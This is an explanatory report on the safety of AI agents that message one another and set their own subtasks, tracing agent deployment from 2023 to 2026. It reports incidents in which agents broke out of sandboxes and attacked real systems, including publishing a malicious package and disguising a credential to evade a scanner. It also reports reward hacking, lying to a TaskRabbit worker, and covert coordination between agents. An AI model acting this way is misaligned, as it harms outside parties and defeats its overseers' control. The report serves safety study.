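# The safety of AI agents that communicate with one another and choose their own tasks

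## What it means for AI agents to communicate and to choose their own tasks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person prompting each one. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, but one connected to a web browser, an email account and a program that reports back the result of each action can book a room or rewrite a company's code. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes agents by the way they plan their own route to a high-level goal and interact with online services, physical infrastructure and other agents for long periods without human intervention.

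An agent that plans its own work may do something its user would have forbidden, and an agent that communicates with other agents may adopt their mistakes or join in their plans. In writing on the subject, an agent's "principal" is the person or organisation it acts for.

### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the model's tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which is one long text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or searching the web. If the output is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and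 sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

Agents plan inside the same loop. Codex has a tool for writing and revising a task plan, and many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. The prompt can only grow to the size of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so an agent far into a task may be working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

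The agent's limits are also written in the prompt. Bolin describes a standing message about the sandbox, the closed computing environment that is meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The message lists the folders the agent may change and when it should ask the user first. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The results of tool calls also appear in the same text as the instructions, so an outsider can plant a sentence on a web page or in a file in the hope that the agent will follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

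Take an everyday job. A local history society asks an agent to organise a one-day conference on canals, in Leeds, in May, for forty people and at most £3,000. The run might go like this:

| Step in the loop | Result that the agent reads back | Who specified the step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: one day, canals, Leeds, May, forty people, £3,000 | – | The society |
| Plan: find a hall, then speakers, then an audience | The plan joins the prompt | The agent |
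| Tool call: search for halls with forty seats | Six halls, two with prices | The agent |
| Tool call: email the two halls with prices | One is free on 16 May | The agent |
| Tool call: pay a £200 deposit | A receipt | The agent, under the society's ceiling |
| Tool call: invite nine historians and offer train fares | Four accept | The agent; nobody had mentioned fares |
| Final message: date, hall and speakers, with a request to approve the programme | The society's reply | The agent, which chose when to stop |

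An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its principal has authorised. The society wrote only one line of this table, and most of the agent's scope is unwritten. For example, the society has not specified whether the agent may pay deposits or promise fares. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a smaller example. The request "buy me new shoes" carries limits on size, budget and timing that any reasonable person would infer, but an agent may pursue the literal request at the expense of everything else the buyer cares about.

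If the society judged the agent by the number of registrations, and the agent registered forty invented people, that would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Misalignment is the broader term for a model pursuing something other than what its developer or user intended. An agent can also cause trouble without either. For example, an agent that offers train fares because conference organisers often do may have guessed wrong.

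### What "self-chosen" can mean

Most of the agent's choices in the conference example are subtasks, pieces of work that it sets itself as steps towards the goal it was given. Every agent does this, and one that did not would be of little use. A subtask can exceed the agent's scope, but the society can at least check whether it served the goal.

An open-ended goal takes that yardstick away. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an experiment called the AI Village, in which four agents each had a computer and internet access and shared a group chat. After they had raised $2,000 for charity, the organisers let them choose their next goal. The choice was only partly their own. The agents settled on an interactive story, but the organisers hinted that this was a little modest for such a team, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold a live event for a hundred people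 to celebrate the story. The agents worked on this for 33 days, and about 25 people came, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. In a later run, AI Digest gave eleven agents the goal "Surprise each other!"

Agents that choose their own tasks may still choose similar ones. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents (a large group that works in parallel and shares information) to work together and each create something impressive. Over half of the agents chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

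An agent can also get work from another agent. When Anthropic had swarms build a fantasy game, one version of the prompt named a single agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. A human had decided who would give the orders, but the loop does not require such a decision. A message from another agent enters the prompt as text, and the model may act on it even if its principal does not know the sender exists. The agent may then do work that no human specified and that has little to do with its original goal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson considers it important to ask how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns.

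### How agents reach one another

Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed them to interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes intentional contact, where someone has instructed the agents to interact, from incidental contact, where agents with independent jobs meet in the same environment.

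In the tightest arrangement, a hierarchy, an orchestrator divides a job among subagents. The history society's orchestrator, for example, might send one subagent to look for halls and another to look for speakers. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a product that already delegates subtasks in this way. The orchestrator uses a subagent much like a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a result. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently in this arrangement but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking.

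Peer agents need a way to communicate, and the people who run them often provide one. The AI Village has a group chat. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum to coordinate a search for flaws in open-source software, and asked them to review each other's findings. Whoever sets up such a forum can read it and close it.

Agents with different owners are harder to supervise, because each owner can inspect and stop its own agent but no single owner can control them all. The society's agent may have to bargain with the hall's booking agent, whose owner wants a higher price. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives a similar commercial example, in which a procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent.

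Unsanctioned communication means messages between agents that their developer or deployer did not intend to be able to communicate. The definition depends on what the developer or deployer intended, so the messages themselves may be harmless. For example, two customers of the same hall might both use agents, and the agents might begin to leave notes for each other in the booking calendar, though neither customer asked for this or would think to look there. Anderson describes a real case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

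Agents can communicate without a messaging system, because anything that one agent can change and another can read can carry information, including a file, a web page or a price. This is as true within a single company as it is between strangers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently been corrupted, and they tried to recover it even though humans repeatedly told them that it had never existed. (This is probably the same episode as the one in AI Digest's account of the story event, which also mentions an imaginary list of 93 people.) Agents can also communicate through prices. In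 a pricing game, Anthropic removed every direct channel between competing sellers, but the agents still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways a group of agents can fail according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

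Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. The agents must prefer the same outcomes, as teammates do, so a conflict between two rivals for one prize doesn't count. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules, the result is weak evidence of how often agents fail in practice, but it does show that competent agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate.

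Conflict involves agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any result, such as war or overfishing, where some other result would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. In economics, such a result is said to lie off the Pareto frontier. They cite GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

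Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Later research found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. The evidence comes from margins, not intercepted messages. The software was much simpler than a modern agent, so collusion may not take much intelligence.

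Of the three failures, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve and agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in both the agents' goals work against the result people want, and more capable agents are better at pursuing their goals.

They also name seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad traits), destabilising dynamics (agents' reactions to one another escalate), commitment and trust (agents cannot make believable promises), emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack) and multi-agent security (new openings for attack). They do not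 claim that the list is complete or that its items never overlap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still cites their work as the reference point for multi-agent risk.

### What would count as added danger

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This test matters because much of what goes wrong in a group of agents would also have gone wrong with one. It became urgent in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how, that month, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages and tasks, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

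Large numbers like these can mislead about how much harm communication causes. A thousand agents can do more harm than one even if they never communicate. Copies of one model may also make the same choice at the same time without communicating, since, as Hammond and colleagues point out, behaviour can line up through a common cause as well as through communication. Selection may also play a part. Anderson suspects that agents were unlikely to find the hidden channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the bad behaviour there may have had more to do with which agents found the channel than with how it affected them.

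A fair comparison would therefore keep the model, the tools, the number of agents and the amount of computation fixed, and compare agents that communicate with the same agents working alone. The questions are whether harm becomes more likely or more severe when agents can communicate, whether it does when they choose their own tasks, and whether doing both increases the danger by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

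## From restricted trials to widely available agents, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. Anyone who wanted one to take actions had to write the supporting software or wait for a place in a company's trial. By 2026, agents were ordinary products with hundreds of thousands of users, and some could start other agents. Models had improved a great deal, but developers had also connected them to more outside systems, and users had become more willing to let them work unsupervised.

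### Tests and hobby projects in 2023

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to find out whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust.

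ARC found the model ineffective at this. It also tested parts of the job, such as making high-level plans and hiring people for small tasks through the website TaskRabbit. In a widely reported exchange, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later explained that people had helped the agent past seemingly trivial obstacles in order to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. The exchange is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie during a task, but not that it could have completed the task alone.

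The negative result had limits too. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), at METR, followed up by testing four simple agents of their own, with stricter rules on human help. They wanted to measure these abilities early because, once a system can copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, it may become much harder to estimate an upper limit on what else it can do.

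The tools that OpenAI offered its customers that month were far more limited than ARC's. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which OpenAI published on 23 March, announced that ChatGPT could connect to outside services, at first only for a small group of users and for developers from a waitlist. Twelve companies, including Expedia and Slack, had built the first plugins, and OpenAI ran two more itself. One was a browser that could fetch web pages but not submit forms. The other ran Python code in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this restriction made the tool less useful but considered it right for a first release. The company's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. OpenAI did not present plugins as a way for agents to reach one another.

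Programmers with access to GPT-4 could write their own scaffolds, and two of these spread quickly in the spring of 2023. According to Fast Company, Toran Bruce Richards wanted an agent that would email him AI news every day, but he found that models struggled with long-term planning and could not refine their approach from feedback as they went. He wrote Auto-GPT in response. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description, describes a program that chains together a model's "thoughts" to achieve whatever goal the user sets, and notes that the development version was often broken.

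The other was BabyAGI, which Fortune (2023) traces to Yohei Nakajima, an investor with little experience as a developer. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company. He decided that his prototype would work better as a general agent for managing tasks. The original BabyAGI drew up a list of tasks and worked through it, but it had no outside tools such as a web browser, so it could only have the model write an answer to each task. Other programmers copied and ran it anyway, partly because the code was simpler than Auto-GPT's.

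A reporter for Tom's Hardware tried both programs and could not find a single practical job that they did well. The scaffolds used the same models as everyone else, and they could prompt those models to plan but could not make them plan well. GPT-4 also tended to make things up and could read only a limited amount of text at once, and OpenAI blamed these two weaknesses for the model's poor results in hacking tests. Both weaknesses do more damage in a loop than in a chat, because a false statement goes back into the prompt, where the model may treat it as a fact at the next step, and an early instruction may no longer fit in the text the model can read.

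Small error rates also add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any error ruins the job. It will finish a twenty-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%, so a modest improvement in the model can turn an unreliable agent into a fairly good one. This calculation ignores the possibility that an agent may notice an error and repair it, but the models of 2023 were bad at that, if Richards was right about how they handled feedback.

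### Agents that use a screen

A plugin could reach only the service its developer had connected. In October 2024 Anthropic released a more general method in beta, described in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The model looked at screenshots and responded with cursor movements, clicks and typing, so in principle it could use any program that a person could. Only developers had access, and several companies, including Canva and DoorDash, had begun trying the method on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

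Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not yet reliable enough for most ordinary computer tasks. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, it succeeded 14.9% of the time when it worked from screenshots, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. Its success rate rose to 22.0% when it could take more steps. The model had trouble scrolling and dragging, and Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

Three months later, on 23 January 2025, OpenAI released a similar agent to consumers. It offered American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro an agent called Operator, which had its own web browser (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Pro cost $200 a month at the time (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator could fill in forms and order groceries. A user could have it do several errands at once by opening a separate conversation for each, but the agents did not work as a team.

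OpenAI had built its 2023 browser so that it could not submit a form, even if the model made a mistake. Operator could submit forms, so OpenAI trained it to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, to hand control to the user when a site required a password or payment details, and to decline banking transactions. On email and financial sites the user had to watch it work, and a second model monitored it for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. Much of this protection depended on the agent recognising which actions were significant. OpenAI acknowledged that no such system was flawless.

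OpenAI released Operator as a separate research preview. Six months later, in July 2025, it moved the agent into ChatGPT, a widely used product, where users could select "agent mode" from a menu.

### Shared standards for tools and messages

When OpenAI launched plugins, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting software to language models. The standard that caught on was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its competitor Anthropic published on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that developers had previously needed to build a custom connection for every new data source. Connecting ten AI assistants to twenty sources in this way would take two hundred connections. With a common standard, each assistant and each source has to support only that standard, which takes thirty implementations.

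OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would follow, according to press reports listed in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. A shared standard makes an agent more useful with little extra work, but it also lets users connect the agent to tools that its developer has never tested. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox does not cover such tools.

MCP was designed to connect agents to tools and data, not to each other. On 9 April 2025, Google published a protocol for communication between agents. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) noted that companies were already using agents to order laptops, help customer service staff and plan supply chains, and argued that such agents would be more valuable if they could work together. A2A gives agents a common way to discover one another's abilities, exchange information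 and coordinate tasks. In the earlier canal conference example, the society's agent might use such a protocol to contact the hall's booking agent.

Google later transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. By then, according to Google, more than 100 companies supported it, with Amazon's cloud division and Cisco among the newest. That number mainly shows commercial interest, because a company can support a protocol without using it. Still, A2A changed developers' intentions. In 2023 they rarely considered contact between agents from different companies when designing them, but two years later a large part of the industry had endorsed a standard for it.

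### Coding agents, personal agents and teams

People first used agents on a large scale for programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public API, which lets other firms' software use its models. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic suggests that software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can test code by running it. A lawyer or doctor may need almost as much effort to verify an agent's answer as to produce one.

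Coding agents also brought teams of agents into everyday use. In October 2024 Anthropic recommended its smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for subagent work. Through 2025 many of the most sophisticated agents, including Claude Code, still worked in a single conversation thread. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 some multi-agent systems ran for hours without human direction. The user of such a system writes one request and may never see the messages the orchestrator sends to its subagents.

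Use of agents grew quickly over the same period. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, found that the share of projects on GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code) with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. By then, Claude Code's users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

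OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, let people use a general-purpose agent outside these companies' products. Its owner installs it on a computer and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. Anyone can run and alter the code, as with Auto-GPT three years earlier, but OpenClaw could use far better models. The owner decides which accounts and files it can reach, so no company requires the kind of confirmations that OpenAI built into Operator. Some owners also signed their agents up to Moltbook, a social network for agents.

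### How long agents run, and how closely people watch them

To find out how people used agents, Anthropic analysed two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first came from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

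For Claude Code, the main measure was the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This figure describes a tiny fraction of use, and it fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects it fell because many new users changed the mix of use and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and subagents working in parallel shorten a turn even as they do more. Unsupervised work could therefore have grown more than turn length did, or less if the longest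 turns mostly reflected slow jobs.

People also approved fewer actions one by one as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

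Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the records allow other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The sample also included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. And an interruption helps only if the user notices the problem in time, which gets harder as more of the work happens in parallel.

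Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. These figures suggest that staff intervened less because the agent needed less help, and not just because they had stopped paying attention. However, an AI company's staff are not typical users, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

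The agent itself initiates some of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains the model to stop and ask, but warns that it may not do so at the right moments. This safeguard is weakest when the agent is confident but wrong, because it then sees no reason to ask.

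Through the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents with a safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because checks by hand showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of about a million. Many of the actions that looked riskiest were probably security tests, though the researchers could not always tell tests from real use.

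### What agents can do and what users let them do

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, the length of these turns should have jumped with each launch. Growing trust among users is a good explanation for the steady rise, although a gradual switch to each new model could also produce it.

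METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had an even chance of completing a software task that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in practice lasted around 42 minutes, but Anthropic itself cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes are elapsed time. An agent that works several times faster than a person could do a five-hour task in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap between what agents can do and what they do in practice.

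Users also have little reason to leave an agent unsupervised when it has only an even chance of success. METR runs its tests with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, but a user whose agent fails half the time may lose an afternoon's work or damage a live system. Some of what Anthropic calls overhang may therefore be sensible caution, which would shrink only as agents became more reliable or their mistakes became easier to undo.

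The June 2026 study measured more directly who decides what. Anthropic examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and had a model list the meaningful decisions in each one. The study separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. In the terms used earlier, users still set most of the goals, and the agent chose most of the steps towards them. The agent also made nearly a third of the planning decisions, including some about when the job was done.

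How much an agent did between messages depended on this division. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution and about sixteen when Claude did most of the planning. Prompts from novices led to about five actions and those from experts to about twelve, a gap that persisted within each kind of work. The people who gave the agent the most freedom were therefore often those best able to judge its results, which makes long chains of actions somewhat less worrying than if beginners had started them.

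Agents were also doing more work on live systems. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A mistake in running software may affect its users before anyone can review it, as they could with draft code.

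These June figures cover only sessions in which a person took part. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where a program or a schedule starts the agent, and acknowledged that this makes up a substantial share of activity. In such runs there may be nobody to answer the agent's questions or interrupt it, so the published averages probably understate how much agents were deciding for themselves by the spring of 2026.

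## How an agent sets its own subtasks and exceeds its assignment

An agent sets most of its subtasks by comparing the current state of the job with the goal. At each turn of the loop, the model uses the latest results to work out what is still missing, then writes an action that might supply it. If the action fails, getting past the failure becomes another subtask.

### From an obstacle to a subtask

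Suppose the history society's agent has picked a hall in Leeds, but the booking form won't take a deposit without a charity number, and the society is not a charity. The agent could ask the society what to do, try the other hall, or enter some other charity's number. Any of these might produce a booking. The society would object strongly to the false number, but it never wrote that down because it didn't foresee the question. The model has to infer the limit from its general knowledge of how people behave. It usually has that knowledge, but the prompt contains the goal and ends with the rejected form, and doesn't mention the limit.

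OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small incident in which a model built to work alone for very long periods found that its commands were hanging because many processes had got stuck. The model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Clearing the stuck processes was a sensible subtask, but the command would have shut down other processes too, regardless of what they were doing.

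Agents can also stop following written limits during a long run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long tasks. Anthropic measured something similar while investigating a security test in which its Mythos 5 model had attacked real systems. Researchers replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers chose moments when the model was already misbehaving, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. But they suggest that a model's own recent actions can influence it more than an instruction it read a few steps earlier, which Anthropic calls a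 "momentum effect".

Training can make a model more likely to keep going when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic prepared training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them, and the second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Users prefer an agent that rarely gives up or asks questions, but such an agent has to guess more often at what it is allowed to do.

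### Mistakes, reward hacking and overreach

If the society's agent enters a false charity number, the action alone is not enough to show what went wrong. The agent may have mistakenly believed that the number belonged to the society. If correcting a belief like this changes the agent's behaviour, that is a good sign that the subtask was a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the player must retrieve a secret from a target system. After failing against the fictional company it was meant to attack, the model found a real one with a nearly identical name, attacked its website, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the episode, adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.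 Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model had therefore carelessly misjudged what it was permitted to do. It almost never checked its assumption, and when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

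When a model reward hacks, it can earn a score that its work doesn't justify. Anthropic used a classifier to flag training episodes in which Mythos 5 had justified working around a constraint. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In another 16%, it guessed at the answer key. In one of these, it concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key. A reviewer would miss such a case by looking only at the score, but would find it by comparing the score with the model's own working.

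An agent can also exceed its scope knowingly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this overreach and defines it by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. The clearest sign is a record showing that the agent understood a refusal and then worked around it. OpenAI describes a model that was trying to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. When it tried to retrieve them, a security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and said, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. This was also reward hacking, because the model tried to copy a solution instead of solving the problem.

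It is often hard to tell what an agent knew. In the Mythos 5 test, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. When Anthropic later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the test. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but Anthropic found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone. The case falls between a mistake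 and deliberate overreach, and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning.

### Three agents that went beyond their task

Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was another capture-the-flag exercise, and again the model had internet access, contrary to the prompt. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise unsolvable. It recognised this and tried to abort, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

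Between these attempts, the model kept looking for another way to reach the secret. It first tried routes within the exercise, then searched more widely and found a machine that belonged to an outside party. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text. In 87% of the reasoning passages Anthropic examined, the model treated these systems as part of the exercise. In about 1%, it mentioned that they might be unrelated. Its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission.

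Anthropic's first search for such cases covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed this one. Staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar severity, and disclosed the incident in September.

In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave its long-running model a less dangerous task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the contest's own instructions, entrants submit results on GitHub, and the model adopted that as a subtask. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

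The harm was mostly a loss of control over unpublished research. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries, including record-breaking ones. OpenAI says that limited, monitored use inside the company brought this and other incidents to light. It paused access to the model and published an account of what happened in July 2026.

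In the third case, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. On 18 June 2026 the agent requested information from an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused part of the request, the agent got round the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data.

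OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity". On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it told the agency that runs the portal. Most of this account comes from Australian officials, who have not explained how the agent got in. The agent's reasoning is not public, so it is unclear whether the agent interpreted the refusal as a prohibition or as a technical fault. Newmoney's *AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents also accessed unpublished bushfire data on a New South Wales government site in June.

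### How much configuration errors explain

In several of these cases, people left connections open, gave contradictory instructions or failed to say which systems were in scope. Given these mistakes, one could argue that the agents did roughly what they were told in badly built settings. In July 2026, Anthropic took a similar view, describing the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, although it still thinks that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all of the incidents.

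The argument works best for the early Opus 4.6, because its prompt was false, its scope was undefined and its command to stop did not work. It also explains part of the Opus 4.7 case, where the real company's name was close to the fictional one and the model could reach the real company's site from the exercise.

This explanation fits the Medicare case much less well, because the agent went around a restriction on the portal. In the GitHub case, conflicting instructions explain the attempt to post publicly but not the hour spent defeating the sandbox. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on the submission when they faced the same obstacle, partly because they were less able to find a weakness. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

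Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to blame on the environment. In replays from the point where it committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs with either level of evidence. It dropped the plan only when a message explicitly stated that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

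Anthropic also tested eight models in the same simulated scenarios. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was out of scope. The others were software and data tasks unrelated to cybersecurity that a model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other jobs |
|---|---|---|
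| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
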